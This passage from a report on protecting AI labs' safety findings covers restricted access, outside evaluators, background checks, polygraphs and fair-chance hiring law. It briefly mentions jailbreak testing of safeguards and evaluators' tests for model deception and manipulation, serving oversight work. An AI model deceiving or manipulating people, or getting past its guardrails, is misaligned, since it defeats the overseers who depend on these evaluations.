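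Some of that delay may already be happening. One of the sources in Geo News said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work if the government classified it. American labs employ many such experts and would then have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for American staff, which could exclude some of the people best able to check a repair.

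Biologists faced a similar choice over bird flu in December 2011, when the biosecurity advisory board asked two teams to leave the methods out of their papers on making the H5N1 virus spread between mammals. Officials hoped to share the methods privately with researchers and health authorities who needed them, but could not find a practical way to do so quickly across borders. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the teams revised their papers, and both papers appeared in full. A lab should therefore decide who will receive the full version of a finding, and how, before restricting it.

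A few routine steps limit the damage that access restrictions do inside a lab. Each item of the highest grade should have a named person who is responsible for the repair and can give another person access within a day. The group should record what it could not do because someone lacked access. It should also ask regularly who outside the lab could fix the problem and whether they know enough to start. For a flaw in another company's software, that may mean giving that company full details and everyone else a summary.

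### What outside evaluators may see

Outside evaluators need some of this data because a lab may judge its own work too generously. OpenAI describes outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation". Evaluators also often create dangerous material. An evaluator who gets past a guardrail has produced a new jailbreak, which needs a grade like any other.

OpenAI published its principles for safety assessments on 22 September 2026. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company wants evaluators to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing an activity's risks adequately. Evaluators would also test whether its safeguards survive jailbreaks and stop a model from giving useful help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would have what OpenAI calls grey box access for these tests, a term that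 usually means partial knowledge of how a system works inside. Labs would get time to fix problems before evaluators publish, and could ask for redactions.

Delaying publication so that a fault can be fixed is standard practice in computer security, and it protects the public as long as the delay is limited. Redactions need more care, because the right to remove a working prompt could also be used to remove an embarrassing conclusion. An agreement could allow redaction only of passages that score 5 or 6 on a grading scale like the one above. Evaluators should also be free to disclose that they left something out and whether it affected their conclusions.

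The first agreements followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study the behaviour and safety of AI models. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods, disputes and publication. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Working on site means a small organisation doesn't have to protect OpenAI's data on its own computers. Written rules on whom evaluators may talk to also protect employees, given the dispute over contacts with METR.

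Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but many safety researchers were disappointed with the programme and said it fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and notes that OpenAI ran the pilot voluntarily, but agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

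Giving evaluators the same access as employees is an awkward standard for dangerous findings, because under least privilege most employees cannot see them either. Evaluators most need the freedom to choose what they look at. If the lab picks the documents, it can influence the result even if it hides nothing the evaluators know to ask for. The lab could give them an index of every finding with its grade and date, and let them request any full item under the same reading rules as staff. It could share any entry too revealing for the index with one evaluator in person.

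Evaluators also bring a risk that employees do not, because one organisation may work for several competing labs. Someone there who learned the worst findings from three labs would be a more attractive target for a spy than anyone at a single lab. The organisation can reduce this risk by assigning different staff to each lab's most dangerous findings, but it would lose some of the benefit of comparing labs, although staff could still compare summaries.

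## What background checks can and cannot detect

Even a lab that gives few people access to its safety data has to decide whom to trust with it. A background check can help with part of that decision by comparing a candidate's claims with records and other people's accounts.

### The parts of a check

A background check can be a database search that takes minutes or a government investigation that takes months. Commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. Investigators for a US security clearance also look into finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. They have legal powers that a private employer lacks, and a candidate who lies to them may be committing a crime.

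| Part | What it can reveal | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A false name or forged document | A stolen identity can pass because the records behind it are real |
| Education | An invented degree | Some universities reply slowly, and an impostor may use a real graduate's name |
| Employment | Invented jobs and unexplained gaps | Many former employers confirm only dates and job titles |
| References | How the person behaved at work | Candidates choose people who like them |
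| Criminal record | Convictions, and sometimes arrests | Records may be out of date or belong to a namesake, and offenders who were never caught have none |
| Credit | Debts that could make a bribe tempting | Illness and divorce also cause debt, and hidden income does not appear |
| Public posts | Threats, or a habit of publishing confidential material | The reader may misread a joke, find the wrong person's account or learn the candidate's religion |
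| Foreign ties | An undisclosed employer, or relatives whom a government could threaten | The answers depend on the candidate's honesty, and many immigrants have such ties |

Several clean results on a background check may give little more assurance than one. Someone who steals an engineer's identity can also claim the engineer's degree, job history and clean criminal record, so the checks on identity, education, employment and criminal history can all miss the same fraud.

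Foreign ties are the hardest background information to use fairly. If 2,000 of a lab's 5,000 staff have close family abroad, treating such ties as a warning sign would put all 2,000 under suspicion. Asking every candidate about paid work, funding and obligations outside the lab is more useful, because the answers are specific and the lab can sometimes verify them.

### Applicants with false identities

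Background checks have their clearest use against impostors, and Anthropic expects such applicants to keep targeting it, as Constantin reports.

Christina Chapman of Arizona helped North Korean technology workers pass as Americans and get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. Prosecutors said the scheme used 68 stolen identities and earned more than $17 million. Employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, where she kept them running so the workers could control them from abroad and appear to be in the United States. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

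A background check can miss an applicant who uses someone else's identity. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which trains employees to recognise online scams, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the applicant had used a real American's identity, with a photograph altered by AI. KnowBe4 noticed when the engineer's new laptop began loading malicious software. The company said that it had lost no data and that new employees start with very limited access.

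The North Korean workers mostly wanted to earn wages for their government, although some also stole data and demanded money for its return. These cases show that impostors can get through ordinary hiring, but they don't show that impostors often seek safety data.

A lab can make the method much harder with a few steps:

- compare the candidate's face with an official photo document, preferably in person
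- check that the person who starts work is the person who gave the interviews
- find contact details for past employers and universities independently, because an accomplice may answer the number on a CV
- hand over the laptop in person, and question any late change of delivery address
- withhold safety data for the first few weeks, and look for remote-control software on the laptop.

Meeting in person is the most valuable of these steps. Software can alter a face during a live video call, and tricks for exposing it, such as asking the candidate to turn sideways, stop working as the software improves. A flight and a hotel room cost little compared with an engineer's salary. Skipping a contractor's workers would leave an impostor an easy way in, but they may earn only a few dollars per task, so their employer would need a cheaper method, such as a check at a local office.

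Mistakes at this stage are usually easy to correct. An honest candidate whose video looked odd can resolve the doubt in an afternoon by showing a passport in person. The lab should apply the same steps to every applicant. Checking only those with foreign names would be unfair and would have missed the workers in Chapman's scheme, who used American names.

These checks do not stop a spy who applies under their own name, because a foreign agency can recruit a graduate whose degree and other documents are all genuine.

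### Criminal records and conduct at work

Employers often treat a criminal record as a sign that someone will behave badly at work, but there is little research on whether this is true.

Minor, Persico and Weiss, in *Criminal background and job performance* (2018), studied 10,699 people whom American companies had hired for sales and customer service, mostly in call centres. About 11% had a criminal record. Those with a record stayed about 19 days longer than comparable colleagues, in jobs that lasted 169 days on average, and were less likely to resign.

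The results for misconduct were less favourable. Sales staff with a record were about 34% more likely to lose their jobs for misconduct. Since companies dismissed roughly 6% of all sales staff for this reason, the difference is about two people in every hundred. The link was weaker in customer service and may have been due to chance. Misconduct here could mean anything from serious wrongdoing to swearing or repeated absence.

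In a larger sample, Minor and colleagues found that misconduct was no less likely where the employer had criminal record information when hiring. Companies that ask for records may differ from those that don't, so this doesn't prove that the information was useless. But it doesn't support the idea that collecting it prevents misconduct.

The US military provides a much larger sample. *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?*, by Lundquist, Pager and Strader, follows 1.3 million people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009, including some with serious convictions whom the military admitted under special waivers. The recruits with these convictions were 32% more likely than similar enlistees to reach the rank of sergeant, and no more likely to leave because of poor performance, according to UMass Amherst. The military discharged 6.6% of them for legal offences, compared with 5% of other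 recruits.

Selection probably explains part of these results. The military admitted people with serious records only after a "whole person" review, and the call-centre companies had rejected many applicants before the study began. Minor and colleagues note that recruits with lesser offences did worse than those with no record, perhaps because the military examined them less closely. The studies therefore support looking carefully at each applicant with a record, but they don't show that a lab could hire such applicants at random and get the same results.

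### How the risk falls with time

An old conviction is weaker evidence about a person than a recent one. The criminologists Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura examined the records of 88,000 people who were first arrested in New York State in 1980. In the National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), they asked how long different groups of them had to go without another arrest before their risk of arrest fell to that of other people the same age.

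For people first arrested at 18, the risk of another arrest fell to that of the general population 7.7 years after a robbery, 4.3 years after an aggravated assault and 3.8 years after a burglary. People first arrested for robbery at 16 took 8.5 years to reach that level, while those first arrested at 20 took 4.4. The general population includes people with records of their own. The risk approached that of people who had never been arrested but did not quite reach it. The data also missed arrests in other states, which would make some people look more law-abiding than they were.

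Soon after a first arrest, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to be arrested again, but the National Institute of Justice later reported that the risks became similar after a long period without another arrest. An employer who holds very old arrests against applicants would therefore be relying on a difference in risk that has largely disappeared.

Later work supports the general pattern. *Providing Another Chance* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) used North Carolina data to argue that employers should estimate risk as of the day of the check, not the day of conviction. After enough time without a new conviction, even the people with the highest initial risk resembled those with the lowest.

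RAND's *Having Trouble Finding Good Workers?* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that among people first convicted of a minor offence at 22, about 3% had a new conviction in the first year, 2% in the fifth and 1.6% in the eighth. It compares them with 20-year-olds with no record, about 2% of whom receive a first conviction within a year. The comparison slightly favours the people with convictions, because people commit fewer crimes as they get older whether or not they have a record. Even so, the figures give a lab little reason to worry about a 35-year-old engineer's single minor conviction at 22.

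### Why these studies cannot predict spying

This research measured arrests, convictions, promotions and dismissals, mostly among soldiers, call-centre workers and members of the public. None of it measured espionage or the theft of data from a lab. A robbery at 18 may help predict another arrest at 21, but it is almost useless for predicting whether a researcher will sell a test result.

A larger study of ordinary employees would probably not help much. Suppose one person in a thousand would seriously misuse confidential data. The 10,699 people in the call-centre study would then include about 11 such people, and only about one of them would have a criminal record. Even if the employers had caught all 11, no statistical method could find a reliable link between criminal records and misuse from so few cases.

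A criminal record can be relevant when the offence relates to the job's duties. A recent conviction for stalking would be a good reason not to let someone search private conversations, and one for selling an employer's data would be a good reason to deny them access to dangerous-capability findings. US law limits how employers may use such records, but in these cases the concern is a specific act rather than a general suspicion of people with convictions.

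### Why many spies passed their first check

Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became a threat only after they had joined. The initial background check therefore often had nothing to find. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than two decades when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He later said that debts from his divorce had pushed him into it.

Other spies were already hostile when they were hired and hid it. Ana Montes had agreed to help Cuban intelligence before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She applied under her own name, with real qualifications, and spied there for 16 years.

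Suppose 10 of a lab's recruits will eventually misuse safety data, and 2 of them intend to when they apply. A perfect initial check would stop only those 2. A check that catches half of them would stop 1 and let in the other 9. That may be well worth the price, but passing the check does not mean the remaining staff are safe. Martin and Mercer add that the evidence for many established personnel security practices is limited.

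### When to check again

Gekker and colleagues argue that labs should repeat background checks periodically and whenever someone's access to sensitive information changes significantly. Repeat checks could reveal new debts, unusual travel or changes in behaviour. The proposal is part of a broader plan for government-supported vetting. The experts they consulted ranked that plan tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place it among the ten most important priorities. The rankings are based on the opinions of 14 workshop participants and seven other specialists who judged how hard each idea would be to carry out.

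Re-checking staff makes sense in principle, because people's circumstances change. The agenda cites Linwei Ding's thefts from Google as evidence that conventional checks are inadequate, but his case gives little support to a stricter check at hiring, because the uploads that prosecutors described began about three years after he joined. A search of company registers in 2023 might have found the business he was founding in China, and Google could then have asked him about it.

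Periodic re-checks can come too late. If people become disloyal at random times, a check every five years will come an average of two and a half years after the change, and a yearly check six months after. Ali Alzabarah accessed thousands of Twitter accounts within about six months, and Xuechen Li allegedly copied xAI's files three days before he resigned.

A second check can also miss what the first one missed. The CIA re-investigated Ames in 1991, six years after he began spying and two years after he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, but did not catch him until 1994. At Twitter, much of Ahmad Abouammo's money went through a relative's account in Lebanon, where an American credit check would not have found it.

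Re-checking makes most sense for the few people who handle the most harmful data. If a check costs $300, checking 5,000 staff every year costs $1.5 million, while checking a named group of 30 costs $9,000. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and put off talented recruits. They also suggest that the government could run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a full clearance. These checks would give labs information they cannot buy.

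A record search will not reveal that someone is threatening an employee's parents abroad. According to Constantin, Anthropic warns in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. A re-check should therefore include a private conversation in which an employee can report such pressure without losing their job. Re-check dates should also be fixed in advance, because if a manager can order a check at any time, an employee who has just complained about safety may reasonably see it as punishment.

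### Polygraphs

A polygraph records physical signs such as heart rate during questioning, and an examiner infers from changes in those signs whether the person is lying. Fear of being disbelieved can produce the same changes as lying. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying, and Ana Montes passed one.

A committee of scientists reviewed the evidence on polygraphs in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The committee found 57 studies good enough to use, all about specific incidents and most of them using staged crimes. In those studies, polygraphs separated lies from truth much better than chance but far from perfectly. The committee expected them to be less accurate in screening, where the questions are vaguer.

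It then calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a more accurate test than the evidence supports.

| How the agency sets the test | Spies who fail | Innocent staff who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To spare innocent staff | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With the second, the share rises to about one in 20, but most of the spies keep their jobs. The shares are low because spies are rare, and any test for something rare has the same problem. The National Research Council calculated that if half the people tested were guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, about 81% of those flagged by a less accurate test would be guilty. If only one in 1,000 were guilty, that share would fall to about 0.4%.

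The committee thought polygraphs probably had some value in deterring spies and prompting confessions. It also warned that too much faith in them could lead an agency to relax its other precautions. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) reports that Congress told the department to take the committee's findings into account when it revamped its polygraph programme.

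Screening questions would be especially awkward at a lab because a researcher who had lawfully reported a danger to a regulator could not comfortably answer no to "Have you ever shared confidential information with an outsider?" The test could expose that researcher and miss a spy trained to stay calm.

American labs mostly cannot use polygraphs. A 1988 federal law generally bars private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or employees, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). Employers also may not ask someone to take a test or punish someone for refusing, according to Boston University's *Polygraph Protection Act*. The law exempts governments and lets the federal government test some private workers who do national security work. If the government begins requiring clearances for sensitive AI research, some lab staff could face polygraphs that their employer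 could not give them.

### Personality tests

*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 online post, suggests screening job candidates for "dark personality traits" such as deceitfulness, aggressiveness and emotional coldness. The reasoning is that these traits are more common among people who deliberately harm their employers, and that a questionnaire is cheap and reaches everyone before they have access.

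The post also raises the most obvious objection, that applicants can hide such traits, particularly while they are trying to get a job, and concludes that using them to screen staff is impractical. A trained spy would presumably hide them best. The link between these traits and insider incidents is also uncertain, because companies rarely report such incidents and the known cases may be unusual.

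Evidence from ordinary jobs is not encouraging either. The call-centre workers had all answered 15 questions about their personalities. Minor and colleagues found that the answers linked to poor results in sales differed strikingly from those linked to poor results in customer service. A lab therefore has little reason to trust such a test for jobs where nobody has tried it. The answers also did not replace criminal records as a predictor of misconduct.

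Personality tests also raise legal problems. Federal disability law bars employers from giving medical examinations before a job offer. In 2005, an appeals court ruled that one well-known personality test counted as a medical examination because it could reveal mental illness. A test that rejects more people from one ethnic group than another may also break discrimination law unless the employer can show that the test predicts job performance.

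Personality tests could also screen out people a lab needs. Someone who distrusts authority and argues with managers may score low on agreeableness, but may also refuse to stay quiet about a dangerous result. A lab would do better to ask former colleagues how a candidate handled confidential material and disagreements at work. Their answers will be imperfect, but they describe how the candidate has behaved.

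## Applying fair-chance and anti-discrimination law

Fair-chance laws limit when an employer may ask about a candidate's criminal record and what it may do with the answer. In San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, a lab has to wait before asking about a record. But a lab can ask a candidate's former colleagues about conduct at work at almost any stage of hiring.

A lab in San Francisco must obey three overlapping sets of rules, so at each step it has to follow the strictest. California's Fair Chance Act has applied since 2018 to employers with five or more staff. San Francisco's older Fair Chance Ordinance covers jobs with at least eight hours of work a week in the city, and is stricter than the state law in several ways. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies whenever an employer buys a report from a background-check company.

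### Whether an AI lab is exempt

California's limits on early questions about criminal history have no exemption for private AI labs as such, however sensitive their data. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) allows criminal justice agencies, some other public bodies and farm labour contractors to ask such questions. It also allows them where a law requires the employer to check criminal records. Only this last exemption could apply to a lab, and only for posts that such a law covers. The exemption usually covers jobs in law enforcement, finance and the care of children or elderly people, according to *Fair Chance Hiring in the Golden State*, a guide from the workers' rights group NELP.

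As of December 2026, no general law requires labs to check the records of staff who handle safety data. A voluntary promise to check them doesn't create such a requirement, and neither does signing the EU's code of practice for AI models, which includes background checks. A law that requires some other body to do the checking doesn't place that requirement on the lab either. If the government began vetting people who do sensitive cryptographic work, as the NSA is considering, a lab would probably still have to follow the fair-chance steps for any check of its own.

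An exemption gives an employer little extra freedom. The employer may ask about criminal history earlier, but it still can't hold a sealed conviction against anyone, and a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination.

### Before the offer

A San Francisco job advert must state that the employer will consider qualified people with arrest and conviction records. An advert that says "Must have clean record" is unlawful anywhere in California. Until the lab makes a conditional offer, it may not ask about criminal history on a form or in an interview, search for it online, or have an automated system look for it. If a candidate mentions a conviction unprompted, the interviewer has to disregard it at that stage.

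A lab can easily break the ban on online searches by accident, because someone reading a candidate's public posts may come across a news story about an arrest. It is safer to have someone outside the hiring decision review the posts and pass on only what the lab may lawfully use, or to leave the review until after the offer.

Identity, education and employment checks can all come first, so an impostor whom they expose never reaches the criminal record check.

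### Disclosure, consent and the report

After the offer, the lab gives the candidate the city's official notice of their rights. If the lab is buying a report, the FCRA also requires the candidate's written permission and a written disclosure in a document that contains nothing else. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires its own disclosure, which needs a separate form because a federal appeals court ruled in *Gilberg v. California Check Cashing Stores* (2019) that an employer had broken the federal rule by putting the state and federal disclosures in one document.

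Small drafting errors can be expensive. A wilful breach of the FCRA carries damages of $100 to $1,000 per person, even if nobody lost anything. A lab that used a faulty form for 2,000 hires could owe between $200,000 and $2 million.

The report may contain records that the lab has to ignore. According to the City and County of San Francisco's *Fair Chance Ordinance*, an employer may never consider

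- an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, unless the case is still open
- a diversion programme, which lets a defendant avoid a conviction by completing treatment or training
- a juvenile conviction, or one that a court has dismissed or expunged
- an infraction, or a conviction for something that is no longer a crime
- a conviction more than seven years old, with narrow exceptions.

Since 10 August 2026, the list has also included out-of-state convictions and open arrests connected with abortion care, gender-affirming care or drag performances, if the conduct is lawful in California. The city doubled its penalties at the same time, according to CalChamber's *San Francisco Expands Fair Chance Ordinance, Adds Greater Protections and Increased Penalties* (2026).

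The three sets of rules have different look-back limits. The FCRA stops background-check companies from reporting most arrests after seven years, but this limit doesn't apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more, and there is no limit for convictions. California stops the companies from reporting convictions more than seven years after the case ended or the person left prison or parole, whatever the salary. San Francisco stops employers from considering convictions more than seven years after sentencing. If someone was sentenced nine years ago and left prison five years ago, the report may lawfully include a conviction that a San Francisco lab must disregard.

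### The assessment and the notices

A lab that wants to withdraw an offer because of a conviction must first make an individualised assessment of the nature and gravity of the offence, the time since the offence or the end of the sentence, and the duties of the job. Under the state rules, the conviction must have a "direct and adverse relationship" with those duties. The test in San Francisco's published ordinance includes whether the job offers an opportunity to commit the same or a similar offence.

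California law does not require a written assessment, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 809* notes. A lab should still write one, because it may have to defend the decision a year later, after the people who made it have left. The California Civil Rights Department's *Fair Chance Act* guide includes a sample form.

If the lab still wants to withdraw the offer, it sends a preliminary notice. The notice must identify the conviction, include a copy of the report, explain that the candidate can dispute the record or offer evidence of rehabilitation, and give a deadline. The FCRA also requires a summary of the candidate's rights. State law gives the candidate at least five business days from receipt to reply, and at least five more if they dispute the record and are gathering evidence. The city allows seven calendar days from the notice.

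San Francisco's 2026 amendments added duties that state law lacks. According to CDF Labor Law's *San Francisco Fair Chance Ordinance Amendments Take Effect August 2026* (2026), the employer must confirm receipt of a timely reply within 14 days, then wait for a reasonable period while it reconsiders. If the candidate makes a reasonable factual case that the refusal rests only on a conviction unrelated to the job, the employer must withdraw the refusal. The final notice is due within 30 days of the reply, or of the original notice if there was no reply, and must mention the candidate's right to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department. The FCRA also requires the notice to name the background-check company and explain how to dispute its report.

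### Two applicants for a conversation-review job

A hypothetical San Francisco lab is hiring two people to read conversations that its filters have flagged. It makes conditional offers to Paul and Ruth on Monday 1 March 2027, and their background check reports arrive on Monday 8 March.

Paul's report shows that a court sentenced him in February 2019 for selling drugs. The conviction is more than seven years old, so the lab can't use it. The city makes exceptions for people who provide services to minors or supervise them, and for some work with dependent adults and people of 65 or over. A lab with teenage users might argue that its reviewers provide services to minors, but reading a stranger's messages doesn't fit that description well. The lab can't lawfully reject Paul for this conviction on any date, and it can confirm his job on 8 March.

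Paul would probably keep the job elsewhere in California too. The state doesn't completely bar employers from considering convictions more than seven years old, but it presumes that a blanket rule counting them is too broad. The lab would have to show that a drug sale eight years ago bears directly on reading conversations, which seems difficult.

Ruth was convicted two years ago of looking up forty customers' addresses while working for a phone company and selling them to a debt collector. The new job would give her the same opportunity, with far more intimate records. Her victims had no way to protect themselves, and little time has passed. These are good grounds for refusing her, provided the lab considers her reply before it decides. The lab finishes its assessment on 8 March and emails her a preliminary notice that day.

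| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 March | The lab emails the preliminary notice |
| 10 March | Under state rules, the email counts as received |
| 15 March | The city's seven days to reply end |
| 17 March | The state's five business days to reply end |
| 18 March | The lab may refuse Ruth, if she has not replied |
| 7 April | Last day for the final notice, if she has not replied |

The earliest date for a lawful refusal is therefore 18 March. Handing Ruth the notice in person on 8 March would bring it forward to 16 March, because the two-day allowance for email would not apply. If she disputed the record in writing and was gathering evidence, the lab would have to wait until at least 25 March.

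Suppose Ruth replies on 15 March with a letter from her current manager, who trusts her with customer refunds. The lab must confirm receipt by 29 March, reconsider, and send any final notice by 14 April. The city requires a reasonable period between the confirmation and a refusal but doesn't define it. If the lab confirmed the same day, a decision on 22 March would be easier to defend than one on 18 March. Even if the letter doesn't change the result, the lab could address the risk by offering Ruth a post without access to conversations.

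The procedure delays Ruth's case by eight working days and does not delay Paul's. The delay is modest for a job that involves reading strangers' private information, and it gives the lab time to discover that the report is about a different person named Ruth.

### New York City and Europe

Since 2021, employers in New York City have had to finish checking education, employment and references before making a conditional offer, and can look at the criminal record only afterwards. If a lab then withdraws the offer, the candidate can be fairly sure that the criminal record was the reason. Californian employers may leave several checks until after the offer, which makes it easier to disguise the real reason for withdrawing it.

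A New York employer may refuse to hire someone over an offence only if it is directly related to the job or hiring them would create an unreasonable risk to people or property. The employer must give the candidate its written analysis and hold the job open for at least five business days. The lab could probably refuse Ruth there as well. New York has no seven-year bar, so the lab might lawfully see Paul's conviction, but employers must weigh the age of the offence under state law. A New York conviction that old may also be sealed soon. The state's Clean Slate Act seals most felonies eight years after sentencing or release, and the courts have until November 2027 to implement it.

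European law is stricter by default. Under Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a private employer may handle data about convictions only where EU or national law authorises it, with safeguards. A signed consent form, which is central to the American procedure, is not enough by itself. Nor can an employer avoid the rule by making an informal phone call. In the 2024 *Endemol Shine Finland* case, a television company asked a Finnish court orally about a contestant's criminal proceedings, and the EU's highest court held that an oral answer from the court's files would count as processing personal data.

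Countries differ in what the law authorises. German employers may generally ask only about convictions relevant to the job. Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR, and an employer there can request a basic check that shows only "unspent" convictions. A fine becomes spent after a year, so if a British court had only fined Ruth, a lab in London would see nothing on the check and would have to learn about her from the phone company.

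| Place | When an employer may ask | Old convictions | Minimum time to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | After a conditional offer | Barred after 7 years, with exceptions | 7 days |
| Rest of California | After a conditional offer | Blanket rules presumed too broad after 7 years | 5 business days |
| New York City | After a conditional offer and all other checks | Weighed case by case | 5 business days |
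| US federal law | Usually at any time | No limit on convictions | A reasonable time, often taken as 5 business days |
| EU | Only as national law allows | Varies | Varies |

### What changed in federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, religion, sex or national origin. It doesn't mention criminal records, but a rule against hiring people with convictions can exclude far more Black applicants than white ones. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and it can be illegal even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, unless the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business.

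In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued guidance on criminal records that advised employers to consider the offence, how long ago it occurred and the job, and to give people a chance to explain. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close its own pending cases of this kind. In June 2026 the Justice Department challenged the constitutionality of the EEOC's long-standing approach to disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The commission voted on 28 October to rescind the 2012 guidance with immediate effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it is also close to dropping much older guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring.

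These changes make little difference to a lab in San Francisco. The EEOC can't repeal Title VII, and applicants can still bring their own lawsuits. California had largely adopted the 2012 approach in its regulations, according to Winston & Strawn's *California FEHC Further Limits Employers' Use of Criminal History* (2017). Under these, state or national conviction statistics are normally enough to show that a policy has a disparate impact, and the employer then has to justify it. A lab that barred everyone with a conviction from its safety teams would probably lose such a lawsuit.

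The federal Fair Chance to Compete for Jobs Act bars federal contractors from asking about an applicant's criminal record before making a conditional offer for work on a federal contract, except for jobs such as those that require access to classified information. A lab that sells its models to government departments should find out which of its jobs the law covers.

### Re-checks of current staff

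Current employees also have legal protection when a lab re-checks their records. Simmons, Kaldor and colleagues write in *Effective August 10, 2026, the Amended San Francisco Fair Chance Ordinance* that California law protects only applicants, while San Francisco also covers employees. But the state's definition of an applicant includes a current employee who seeks a different post, and one whose record the employer reviews because of a change in ownership, management, policy or practice. A lab that introduces its first yearly re-check has changed its policy, so it should give everyone affected the full procedure.

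San Francisco's protection extends beyond dismissal to other adverse actions, including classifying employees in a way that tends to deprive them of opportunities. Removing a researcher from a dangerous-capability team because of a conviction could qualify, even if their salary stays the same. The lab should send the preliminary notice before making the removal final. The seven-year limit also applies, and a conviction that was six years old when the researcher joined will soon pass it.

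California generally requires a new disclosure and consent for every background report on an employee, including re-checks, unless the employer suspects wrongdoing. A lab should also avoid reopening a conviction it has already accepted, unless something material has changed, such as the duties of the job. California imposes this rule on labour contractors when they re-check their pools of workers, and it would be fair for salaried staff too.

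The same regulations apply when a labour contractor supplies a lab's reviewers. The lab may not tell the contractor to send only workers without convictions. It can ask about a worker's record only after making that person a conditional offer, and must then follow the same steps.

### Nationality and export rules

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship or immigration status. Title VII forbids discrimination by national origin, including against people on temporary visas. A lab that turned away a refugee because she was born in Iran could break both laws.

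The Act makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires employers to distinguish by citizenship. Access to classified information, for example, generally requires US citizenship. An informal request from an agency does not qualify, so if the NSA merely asked labs to keep foreign cryptographers away from certain findings, a lab that moved a permanent resident off the work would be taking a legal risk.

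Export law can also require labs to distinguish between staff by nationality and immigration status. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country and may need a licence. The rule covers engineers on temporary visas, but not permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. Whether a licence is needed depends on the person's nationality and the technology. Most safety data is probably not controlled, and published information generally isn't, but a red-team transcript with unpublished steps for producing a listed pathogen could be.

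Employers have made expensive mistakes by applying export rules too broadly. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that the company discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying because it wrongly believed export law excluded them. The government dropped that case in 2025 before a court ruled on the allegations.

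User conversations come under a different security rule. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted jobs that would give certain people access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data, such as health information on more than 10,000 people. The rule covers people who live in China, Russia, Iran or a few other countries, or who work for those countries' governments or companies tied to them. A Chinese citizen reviewing chats from Shanghai would probably be covered, but one living in San Francisco and working only for the lab generally would not.

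California goes further than federal law by barring employers from discriminating by immigration status unless they have clear and convincing evidence that federal immigration law requires them to. The regulation makes no exception for export law, so a lab that excluded a visa holder on export grounds would presumably have to argue that federal law overrides the state's. A lab should therefore first check whether export law controls any of the data, since otherwise it has no reason to ask about status. If a specific item is controlled, the lab can ask everyone due to see it the same short question about their status, separately from the form that proves their right to work.

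### What "ban the box" did to hiring

Fair-chance laws grew out of a campaign to "ban the box", the tick-box on job application forms that asks about convictions. Economists have tested whether removing it helps, and the results are uncomfortable.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws there barred job applications from asking about criminal records. Where employers asked, applicants without a record received 63% more callbacks than those with one, so the question had been hurting people with convictions. But at companies that had to remove the question, white applicants' lead in callbacks over similar Black applicants grew from 7% to 43%. Some employers seem to have guessed who had a record from the applicant's race,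 which is illegal but hard to prove in any one case.

*The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) used a national survey to compare actual employment in places that had adopted ban-the-box policies with employment in places that had not yet done so. Employment among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree fell by 3.4 percentage points.

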